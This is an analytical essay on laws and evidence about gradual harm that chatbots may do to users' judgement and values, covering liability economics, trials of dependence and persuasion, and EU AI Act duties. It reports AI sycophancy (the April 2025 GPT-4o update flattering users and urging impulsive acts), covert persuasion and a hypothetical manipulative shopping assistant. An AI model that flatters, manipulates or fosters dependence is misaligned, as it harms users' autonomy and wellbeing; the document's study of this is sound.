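# Laws and regulations against slow harm from AI to people's values and judgement

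## Why slow harm escapes the pressures that correct AI products

Slow value harm is damage to a person's judgement, independence or values that builds up through long use of an AI product and is hard to see at any one moment. These products are mostly chatbots, both general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and companion chatbots designed or used for an ongoing emotional or social relationship. ChatGPT came out in 2022, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, put its audience at over 800 million people a week. Many of these people bring their work, quarrels and private worries to a chatbot, and some effects of doing so will take years to show. Product safety law, consumer law and negligence law all predate chatbots, and legislators have begun to write new rules for them, but it is far from clear that any of this law can address such gradual harm.

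Slow harm is hard to correct partly because people often enjoy what harms them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a 2026 paper by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, compares the immediate benefits of chatbots with their possible long-term harms. A chatbot's companionship relieves loneliness now but may, over time, leave a person less able to tolerate the friction of human company. Its help with thinking saves effort but may later weaken recall and critical thinking. The paper attributes the problem partly to how companies train the models, which rewards whatever users prefer in the moment. It also reports that long-term use benefits some people, notably those who already have a moderate circle of friends, so slow effects are not always harmful.

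Manipulation, one of three forms of slow value harm, is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's ability to decide for themselves. A shopping assistant might keep notes on a customer's worries about ageing and, over some months, raise the subject a little more often, always just before it recommends a face cream. No single message would look bad. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that research on manipulative chatbots has concentrated on what is visible within one session, and that persuasion spread across many sessions is harder to detect.

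Dependence is reliance on an AI product that a person finds hard to reduce and that crowds out their own abilities or relationships. For example, a woman lets an assistant draft one awkward message to her sister, then all of them, and two years later cannot face phoning her. *Who's in Charge?* found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions like this, and users appeared to follow them word for word.

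Value erosion is a change or weakening in what a person or society cares about that happens in a way they would not endorse. For example, a man who used to value friends who argued with him might spend his evenings with a chatbot that never does, and gradually stop minding that those friends have drifted away, even though his earlier self would have minded a lot. People also change their values for good reasons, and the difficulty of telling the two cases apart is a problem for any law on the subject.

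### Correction in four steps

For a harmful AI product to be corrected, people have to notice the harm, trace it to that product, and put enough pressure on the firm to make it change the product. This has to happen soon enough to affect the firm's decisions. The pressure can be legal, but it can also come from ridicule or lost customers.

All four steps worked for OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI conceded in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users noticed at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that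 one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

The fault was easy to trace because the behaviour had changed in the same two days as the model. Engineers found that training had relied too heavily on exchanges that users liked, and that a new signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. The fault quickly embarrassed the company in front of an audience that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million people a week. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday night, the company rewrote the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

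OpenAI had compared the sycophantic version with the old one in an A/B test, where a small group of real users tries the new version while others keep the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the sycophantic version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of the staff who try out models by hand felt that something was off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and relied on the A/B results. Its own testing therefore favored the harmful version, and outsiders caught the problem only because the sycophancy was so extreme.

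The rollback was also limited. OpenAI withdrew the most obviously sycophantic version after four days, but returned to one from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT went on flattering some users less obviously through the spring and summer, until a less validating model, GPT-5, became the default in August. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how common such crises are, or whether ChatGPT caused each one.

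### Where the steps fail

The first difficulty is noticing the harm. A company watches ratings, return visits and time spent, and slow harm to people's values can raise all of these. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, observes that behaviours which erode a person's autonomy, such as anticipating wishes and saving effort, tend to count as successes on measures of engagement and efficiency. The A/B test of April 2025 suggests that the same is true of chatbots. OpenAI's first warning, in March of that year, came as praise, in emails to Altman from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

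The user is also badly placed to notice the harm. Denton and colleagues remark that professional work with AI may wear down the expertise a person needs to supervise the AI. Something similar presumably holds for judgement in general.

Even someone who notices the harm may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused it. Over several years people change jobs, partners and cities, they use more than one chatbot, and the chatbots themselves change (OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year). *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, describes the traditional rule for uncertain causes, under which a defendant pays only if the probability that it caused the loss is above 50%. Suppose that ten of 100 heavy users of a companion app withdraw from their friends, four because of the app and six who would have done so anyway. The chance that the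 app caused any one of these withdrawals is 40%, so all ten users lose in court and the firm pays nothing for the four injuries it caused. Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which the firm would pay 40% of each of the ten losses, a total that matches the harm it did. But someone must first establish that the app accounts for four cases in ten, which requires a comparison with similar people who did not use it.

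The third step, imposing a cost, depends on who is annoyed. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that it reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model back. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and explained that users had preferred its warmth and that their feedback had directly shaped later models. Three days before that date, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were in revolt again. OpenAI was under pressure from its customers throughout, but much of that pressure was against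 correcting the product.

Slow harm can also appear after the model that caused it has been withdrawn. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 21 months, so a harm that appeared eight years after its release would surface more than six years after its removal. By then there would be no update to roll back, and quite possibly everyone who approved the model would have left the company.

### Reputation, competition and user choice

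Some people reasonably argue that the market will correct harmful AI products without new laws. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) makes this argument for products in general. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales after an outbreak of E. coli, and Audi lost 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. Firms know they could suffer such losses, so they take care in advance. The pressure is greatest on widely sold products, because journalists and regulators have the most reason to look for faults in them and their makers have the most to lose. Polinsky and Shavell add that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from product liability, and that each dollar it delivers to victims costs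 more than a dollar in legal expenses.

ChatGPT is very widely sold, and OpenAI made it safer in 2025 while the first lawsuits over deaths were still pending. The company released a less validating model, prompted users to take breaks and searched for conversations about self-harm. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users were choosing the older GPT-4o on a given day. Someone who trusts the market could fairly say that a slow harm had come to light and that the firm had dealt with most of it within a year.

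But Polinsky and Shavell make an exception that closely fits slow harm to values. They write that market pressure weakens when losses are small or infrequent, hard to trace to the product, hidden, or delayed by many years, and that this can happen even with a widely sold product. Their own examples all involve sudden, frightening events. In the Audi case, there may have been no mechanical fault. Buyers react to the harm they believe a product causes, so a firm can lose sales over a safe car while customers keep using a harmful chatbot. The 0.1% figure is weak evidence that users no longer wanted warmth, because most had moved to successors that OpenAI had deliberately made warmer.

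Competition has a similar gap, which Shavell identifies. Buyers compare products by their full price, meaning the market price plus the harm they expect to suffer. Say a safeguard costs $5 per user and cuts the expected harm from $20 to $5. If buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, the safeguard lowers the full price by $10 and the careful firm wins customers. If buyers know only the average risk of such products, they see only that the careful firm charges $5 more, so no firm pays for the safeguard. Chatbot users are at best in the second position. They may have heard that chatbots can be habit-forming, but they can't tell which ones are worse. I would therefore trust the market to correct harms that make the news, but trust it much less to correct other harms.

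### When a harmful feature pays

Where customers impose no cost, the law may. A firm that cares only about money will drop a harmful feature only if

p × D / (1 + r)^T > G

Here p is the chance that the firm will have to pay, D is the harm (which damages are meant to match), T is the number of years before payment, r is the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future money, and G is the present value of what the feature earns.

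Take a feature that earns $10 per user per year for eight years and causes $200 of harm to that user in year 8. The discount rate is 10%, and so is the chance of having to pay. The earnings are worth 10/1.1 + 10/1.1² and so on up to 10/1.1⁸, which comes to $53.35 today. The harm is worth 200/1.1⁸, or $93.30. The firm expects to pay a tenth of that, $9.33. It therefore comes out $44.02 ahead on a feature that does $39.95 more damage than it earns. (The sum leaves out whatever enjoyment users get beyond the price. For a product that people love this is a serious omission, and defenders of such features will say so.)

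This feature becomes unprofitable if p rises above 57% (53.35 divided by 93.30), or if a court multiplies the damages by more than 5.7. Under Shavell's general rule, damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer pays. Here that means ten times the harm, or $2,000, which raises the expected payment to the full $93.30.

Delay greatly weakens deterrence. If the $200 fell due in year 1, with the same earnings, a 29% chance of paying would be enough to deter the firm. If it fell due in year 20, it would be worth $29.73 today, and the firm would keep the feature even if it were certain to pay. On these figures, even certain payment stops deterring the firm once the delay exceeds about 14 years. Beyond that point, better proof and stricter enforcement cannot deter the firm on their own, and the law has to make the payment larger or earlier, or take away the earnings.

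Legal mechanisms differ in which of these terms they change. Two of the mechanisms discussed below are the duty of care, which requires a firm to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others, and the duty of loyalty, which requires a firm to put the interests of the person owed that duty ahead of the firm's own.

| Mechanism | Main term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to monitor users | p up, T down | Early evidence ties the harm to the product while the firm still sells it |
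| EU ban on manipulative systems | p up, T down, a fine in place of D | A regulator can act without waiting for each victim to sue |
| Rules on product features | G down | A firm that complies gives up the feature's earnings |
| Duties of care and loyalty | p up | Users gain a claim that they might otherwise lack |
| Lawsuits by users | p up, sometimes D up | Each suit adds to the chance of paying, and punitive damages add to the sum |
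| Actions by public authorities | p up, sometimes D up | One authority can act for millions of people who would never sue alone |

### Liability or regulation

Some of these mechanisms make the firm pay after the harm, and others set rules beforehand for what it may do. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, names four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and how much the system costs to run.

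OpenAI has conversations and A/B test results that a regulator lacks, which favours liability over rules set in advance. An official who had to set a limit on a chatbot's warmth would probably get it wrong, whereas a firm that expects to pay for harm can weigh the warmth against the harm for itself.

The chance of escaping suit, by contrast, favours regulation. Victims are usually the best people to enforce the law, because they know that they are hurt and often by whom. Shavell's counterexample is an odourless, invisible carcinogen, whose victims do not know that anything is happening to them, and slow harm to values seems very similar. Administrative costs also favour regulation. Liability is cheap to run when accidents are rare, since nobody goes to court until one happens, but expensive when a harm affects millions of people a little at a time. A person sues only if the suit costs less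 than the loss, and few suits cost less than $200.

Firms differ in their ability to pay claims. A small maker of companion apps may have dissolved by year eight. OpenAI, valued at $500 billion in late 2025, could pay many claims, although paying $200 to each of 800 million users would cost $160 billion.

With the factors split like this, Shavell recommends using both regulation and liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) shows that regulation alone falls short because the regulator knows too little, that liability alone falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay, and that a combination generally does better than either. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) considers a third tool, a tax equal to the expected harm. A firm would pay it at once and with certainty, so neither p nor T could reduce its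 effect. He would still apply liability in full and use the tax only to make up for the suits that nobody brings. To set such a tax, the state would have to estimate the expected harm per user, and researchers have only begun to collect the measurements needed to do this for slow value harm.

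## What studies have measured of dependence and changed judgement

Researchers have run randomised trials of chatbot use lasting up to eight weeks, and surveys that follow users for about a year. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to versions of a product at random, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the product. In a survey, people choose how much to use a chatbot, and the heavy users may have been different to begin with. Trials are therefore better evidence of cause, but surveys last closer to the time slow harm would take to appear.

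### Emotional dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The regression coefficients on daily use were 0.10 for dependence, 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising, on scales that run to four or five.

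The study did not randomly assign how long people spent, however, so those who were already growing attached may have talked more. Most participants also showed very little dependence. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and scored 1.45 out of 5 for dependence after the first week. Voice users were slightly less dependent than text users, but the difference faded with heavy use. This comparison is also hard to interpret because it holds time spent constant, and the voices themselves made people talk for longer.

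A larger British trial gives firmer evidence because it varied the chatbot's warmth at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, report it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to openly relationship-seeking. The 2,028 participants, a census-representative sample of UK adults, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial.

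Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones made users sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points out of 100), more reliant on the chatbot (2.7 points) and keener on AI companionship in future (5.8 points). Over the same month, the warm versions became less engaging, and their lead over the cold ones on that measure fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Addiction researchers distinguish wanting a thing from liking it, and 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warmth produced an estimated one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discussed emotional matters rather than politics, there was one extra case for every 11.

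Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put people off. This matters for commercial products because the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway in warmth from the unadjusted model to that peak. The one measure that did not rely on users describing their feelings was whether they chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial, and 44% did. Participants were twice as likely to do so after a month of use as people in a parallel study were after a single conversation, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

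None of this amounts to a clinical addiction, and researchers have not settled how to measure dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared dependence scales with young adults' own accounts of their dependence on chatbots and found that the two did not match. Those who considered themselves dependent used chatbots more often than the others but did not differ in session length. A regulator who counted only long sessions could miss them.

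### Loneliness and well-being

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, reports that they relieved it more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness companion had better well-being than those without one. Daily texting with a chatbot helped less than daily texting with a human peer, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

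Some research on benefits comes from people with a financial interest in the results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a trial of the wellness app Flourish, discloses that two of its authors work for the app's maker and sit on its board, and that a third author holds shares in the company. Authors without such ties led recruitment and data collection.

In the British trial, users of warm and cold versions did not differ in emotional health after a month (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another, so an interval this narrow makes a sizeable effect in either direction unlikely. Social health showed no clear difference either. People whose conversations were about emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics,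 by 0.06 standard deviations. In the MIT trial, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across all the groups. Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Year-long surveys tend to find signs of harm. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people who felt more emotionally isolated made more social use of chatbots four months later, and those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore reinforce each other, but some other problem could be causing both to increase.

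Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no significant direct association with later well-being, only an indirect one. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey spent less time with others and felt worse. These indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't establish which came first. Heavier users and happier people were both less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the answers the 743 missing people would have given remain unknown.

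### Skill and critical thinking

Loss of skill is easier to test, because a researcher can take the AI away and watch what people do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading comprehension experiment in which 85 people had AI help and 83 did not, and then everyone worked alone. The people who had lost their AI help solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for the others, and they skipped more problems. The paper had already found the same pattern in mathematics.

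*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking a simulated assistant for help. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This is weak evidence that asking for help caused the worse performance, because participants chose whether to ask, and poor puzzle-solvers probably asked more. The paper suggests that the problem is less the AI than the loss of independent thinking, and that partial hints or delayed help might preserve such thinking.

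Both experiments measured short-term effects. A person who has just lost a helper may be out of practice with that kind of puzzle, or only annoyed, and could be back to normal the next day. Losing a skill is also not always a harm. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. According to the paper, the loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Critical reading is presumably such a skill, and persistence may be too. It would be much harder to persuade a court that getting worse at logic puzzles is damage.

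### Political opinions

One conversation with a chatbot can change a person's political opinions, and part of the change can last for weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for nine minutes on average with a model that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that a smaller share of AI's effect lasted, 14%. It also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional charity fundraisers, and about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

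*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The effects on behaviour were unrelated to the effects on attitudes, so a survey of opinions could miss a change in what people do.

In most of these experiments the persuasion was open and brief, unlike the shopping assistant's gradual pitch for face cream. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested assistants that subtly argued, over eight weeks of ordinary use, for one side of the debate on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. For comparison, other participants had a single open conversation on the subject, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. That was ten times the effect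 of the stealth persuasion. The estimated effect of stealth persuasion on a vote was one percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so there may have been no effect.

This is the most direct test of slow manipulation so far, and it should lower estimates of how easy such manipulation is. But it covered only one political issue, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the model, or their choice of models, may explain the modest result. A company with millions of customers could try thousands of approaches and keep whichever sold the most products.

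### Moral judgement and values

Sycophantic chatbots affect how people judge their own conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those given a disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in written scenarios. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not weaken its influence. Participants also preferred the sycophantic responses, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the chatbot that gave them.

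The same paper tested 11 commercial and open models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, so the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment was not unusual.

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.04 points are therefore the difference between a chatbot that flattered users and one that criticised them, and some of that difference may be due to the criticism. In the published paper, they acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline and say that people often took neutral answers for approval. They measured the effects immediately after a single conversation, so the study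 cannot show whether anyone's judgement changed permanently.

Two smaller experiments did include a later follow-up. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from fixed moral rules and the other from whatever produces the most well-being overall. Each group moved towards its chatbot's view. Right after the discussion, the groups were 0.90 standard deviations apart on rule-based thinking and 0.98 apart on outcome-based thinking, both large gaps by the usual conventions. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap on rule-based thinking had shrunk by two fifths, though the paper calls the decay slight. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered particular arguments without changing their general outlook.

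In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9. A chatbot then tried to make harsh ratings more lenient and lenient ones harsher. Average harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and stood at 6.8 about two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than one that made small talk, which the researchers take to mean that they had not noticed the persuasion. However, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The researchers report extra analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the scenarios they used for comparison started near the middle, where there was little room to drift.

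A lasting change in moral views is not necessarily value erosion. Someone who hears a good argument for putting outcomes first and still accepts it two weeks later may have learned something. People appear to weigh the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

Some changes fade quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how people prioritise the basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. After working with a language model, participants gave more weight to personal concerns, even when the model acted only as a thinking partner and pushed no particular view. By the next task, their priorities had moved back towards where they started. Such a brief shift is poor evidence that AI erodes values over time, though it could affect a decision someone makes during the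 conversation.

The largest study outside the laboratory is *Who's in Charge?*, which used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs that Claude had encouraged. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that did not seem to be their own, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. The study found no case in which a user's value judgements had been distorted in this way. It warns against concluding much from this, because it could detect such harm only if the user recognised it in the same conversation. It also examined each conversation separately, so it could not have detected a change that took months.

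### How long researchers have watched

None of these trials exposed people to a chatbot for longer than eight weeks. The longest follow-up after a randomised conversation was four and a half months, in the fundraising experiment. The longest observational study covered two years. It was led by Aalto University in Finland and concerned mental health and social life. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports its finding that companions gave comfort at first but could later draw users away from important human relationships. For moral judgement, the longest follow-up is 16 days, and no published study seems to have tracked anyone's values over years of AI use. A project at the Oxford Internet Institute will come a little closer, with a randomised trial of whether prolonged chatbot use changes how people perceive one another.

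Short trials miss harm that takes years to develop, and they can pick up effects that don't last. The appeal of the warm chatbots, for example, partly wore off within a month. Multiplying a four-week result by 26 therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of the effect over two years.

Surveys last longer, but researchers struggle to use them to separate the effect of heavy use from the reasons for it. If heavy users of a companion app are twice as likely to be lonely as light users, the app might have made them lonely, or lonely people might have been more likely to use it heavily. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but a divorce or an illness during the study could raise both loneliness and use.

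Self-reports are unreliable too, since people whose judgement has weakened may not notice it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Better evidence would come from comparing randomly chosen groups of users over years, using their behaviour as well as their answers. AI companies are best placed to do this, and a law could require them to.

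### What the evidence could prove in court

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it harmed a particular person. The British trial is good evidence that a chatbot's warmth can cause attachment. It could also support a claim of design defect, a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Such a claim often depends on whether the maker could have chosen a safer design. The trial compared warmer and colder designs of the same model, and users found the colder ones just as helpful.

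Specific causation, meaning that the product harmed a particular plaintiff, is much harder to prove. Based on the trial's figures, roughly 25 in 100 users of the warm versions came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, against 21 in 100 users of the cold ones. Warmth therefore accounts for about four of the 25 cases, and the chance that it caused any one of them is about one in six. With emotional conversations added, the figures are about 27 and 18, and the chance is one in three. The traditional rule that Shavell describes requires a probability above 50%, so all of these users would lose on statistics alone unless the product more than doubled the risk. Medical evidence about a particular plaintiff's own case might still improve their chances.

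The trial would be more useful under proportional liability, because a court could order the firm to pay a sixth or a third of each loss. But the users would still have to show a loss, and the defence would point out that the same trial found no measurable effect of warmth on emotional or social health after a month.

The research is more useful for showing that a firm could have foreseen a harm than for proving that the harm occurred, because foreseeability takes less evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to claim later that they had no warning, since their own staff co-wrote some of the studies. The March 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI staff linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence. *Who's in Charge?*, co-written by Anthropic staff, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

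A regulator with the power to act on risk could rely on average effects, and on sycophancy tests like those of Cheng and colleagues, which anyone can repeat on a new model. It would not need to identify a victim. For dependence and sycophancy, this evidence is probably enough to justify asking a company for its own data.

There is much less evidence to support a claim of value erosion. A plaintiff would have to show that their values had changed over the years, that the chatbot had caused the change, and that they would not have endorsed it. The two experiments that followed moral judgement for two weeks used chatbots instructed to argue for a position, and they can't establish any of this for someone who used an ordinary assistant for five years.

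## Duties to monitor users over years

To win such a case, the plaintiff would need measurements of users from before they started using the assistant and for years afterwards. AI companies could collect these more easily than anyone else, but no law yet clearly requires them to. The European Union comes closest, with its AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI products according to their risk, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which regulates online platforms and search engines.

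### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Post-market monitoring means collecting evidence about a product's effects after it goes on sale. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to do this by collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act (European Commission, *Article 72*, official text). Compliance includes managing risks to health and fundamental rights, so a provider might have to look for signs of users becoming dependent on the system. But the article does not mention long-term effects on users, and a provider could easily read it as a duty to watch only for errors.

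Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of several listed harms, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system for harmful patterns. This reporting duty is poorly suited to slow harm. If a man gradually stops minding the loss of his friends while his chatbot works as designed, there is no malfunction, and no incident on any particular day, so the 15 days never begin.

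Most ordinary assistants also fall outside both articles. A stand-alone AI system is high-risk only if its intended use appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. One member state asked whether self-help chatbots should be added. The European Commission, the EU's executive, replied in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that most of them fit none of the listed uses. A chatbot that reads emotions from a user's voice or face can be high-risk, and one marketed as a treatment for a mental illness probably falls under medical device law, but a companion chatbot that only exchanges text fits neither description.

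A general assistant could still become high-risk in another way. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its instructions, technical documents and marketing do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An assistant advertised as good at everything, including sifting job applications, might qualify. But the provider could avoid this by clearly excluding such uses, and the guidelines will not be binding even when final.

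These rules have also been delayed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, including the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 seem to have formally applied since August 2026, but they cover few systems until the classification rules apply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027, and by the summer of 2026 the Commission had not published its final guidance on incidents.

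The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Omnibus's new Article 75, which makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. If a monitoring duty ever covered such assistants, the AI Office could demand the data and compare different companies' products. A companion app built on another company's model would normally stay with a national authority, and several member states have yet to appoint theirs.

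The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation if they fall within the annex's eight areas and are as risky as the uses already listed. For its 2026 review, it searched a database of 3,791 AI incidents, most of them taken from news reports. It decided to monitor companion chatbots closely and collect more evidence before changing anything. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for sudden harms, which journalists report, but slow harm produces few news stories however common it is. The Act also does not require the makers of these chatbots to collect the evidence the Commission is waiting for.

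### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

The AI Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

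The code's appendix describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The shopping assistant that plays on its customers' fear of ageing might fit this description if enough people used it. Dependence and unplanned flattery fit less well. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health and fundamental rights, so a company could add dependence to its list, but only if it decided that the risk was systemic.

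The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to monitoring their models after release, including in their own products. OpenAI therefore has to monitor what its models do in ChatGPT. The code's examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding bugs, and support for academic studies of a model's effects. A separate measure mentions surveys of people affected by a model, including vulnerable groups. Companies have wide freedom to choose among these methods. User feedback is probably the cheapest, and it was also the signal that misled OpenAI in April 2025. The code's examples do not include a randomised comparison of users over time.

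The rules for when a company must act are also poorly suited to slow harm. For each of the four risks, signatories define tiers based on a model's capabilities, and if the risk is unacceptable they must reduce it, restrict the model or withdraw it. A tier for manipulation would therefore be based on how persuasive a model can be. Slow harm depends more on how a product affects people who use it every day, and a mildly persuasive model with a good memory might do more of it than a much more persuasive model. Companies may add other measures to the tiers, but they don't have to.

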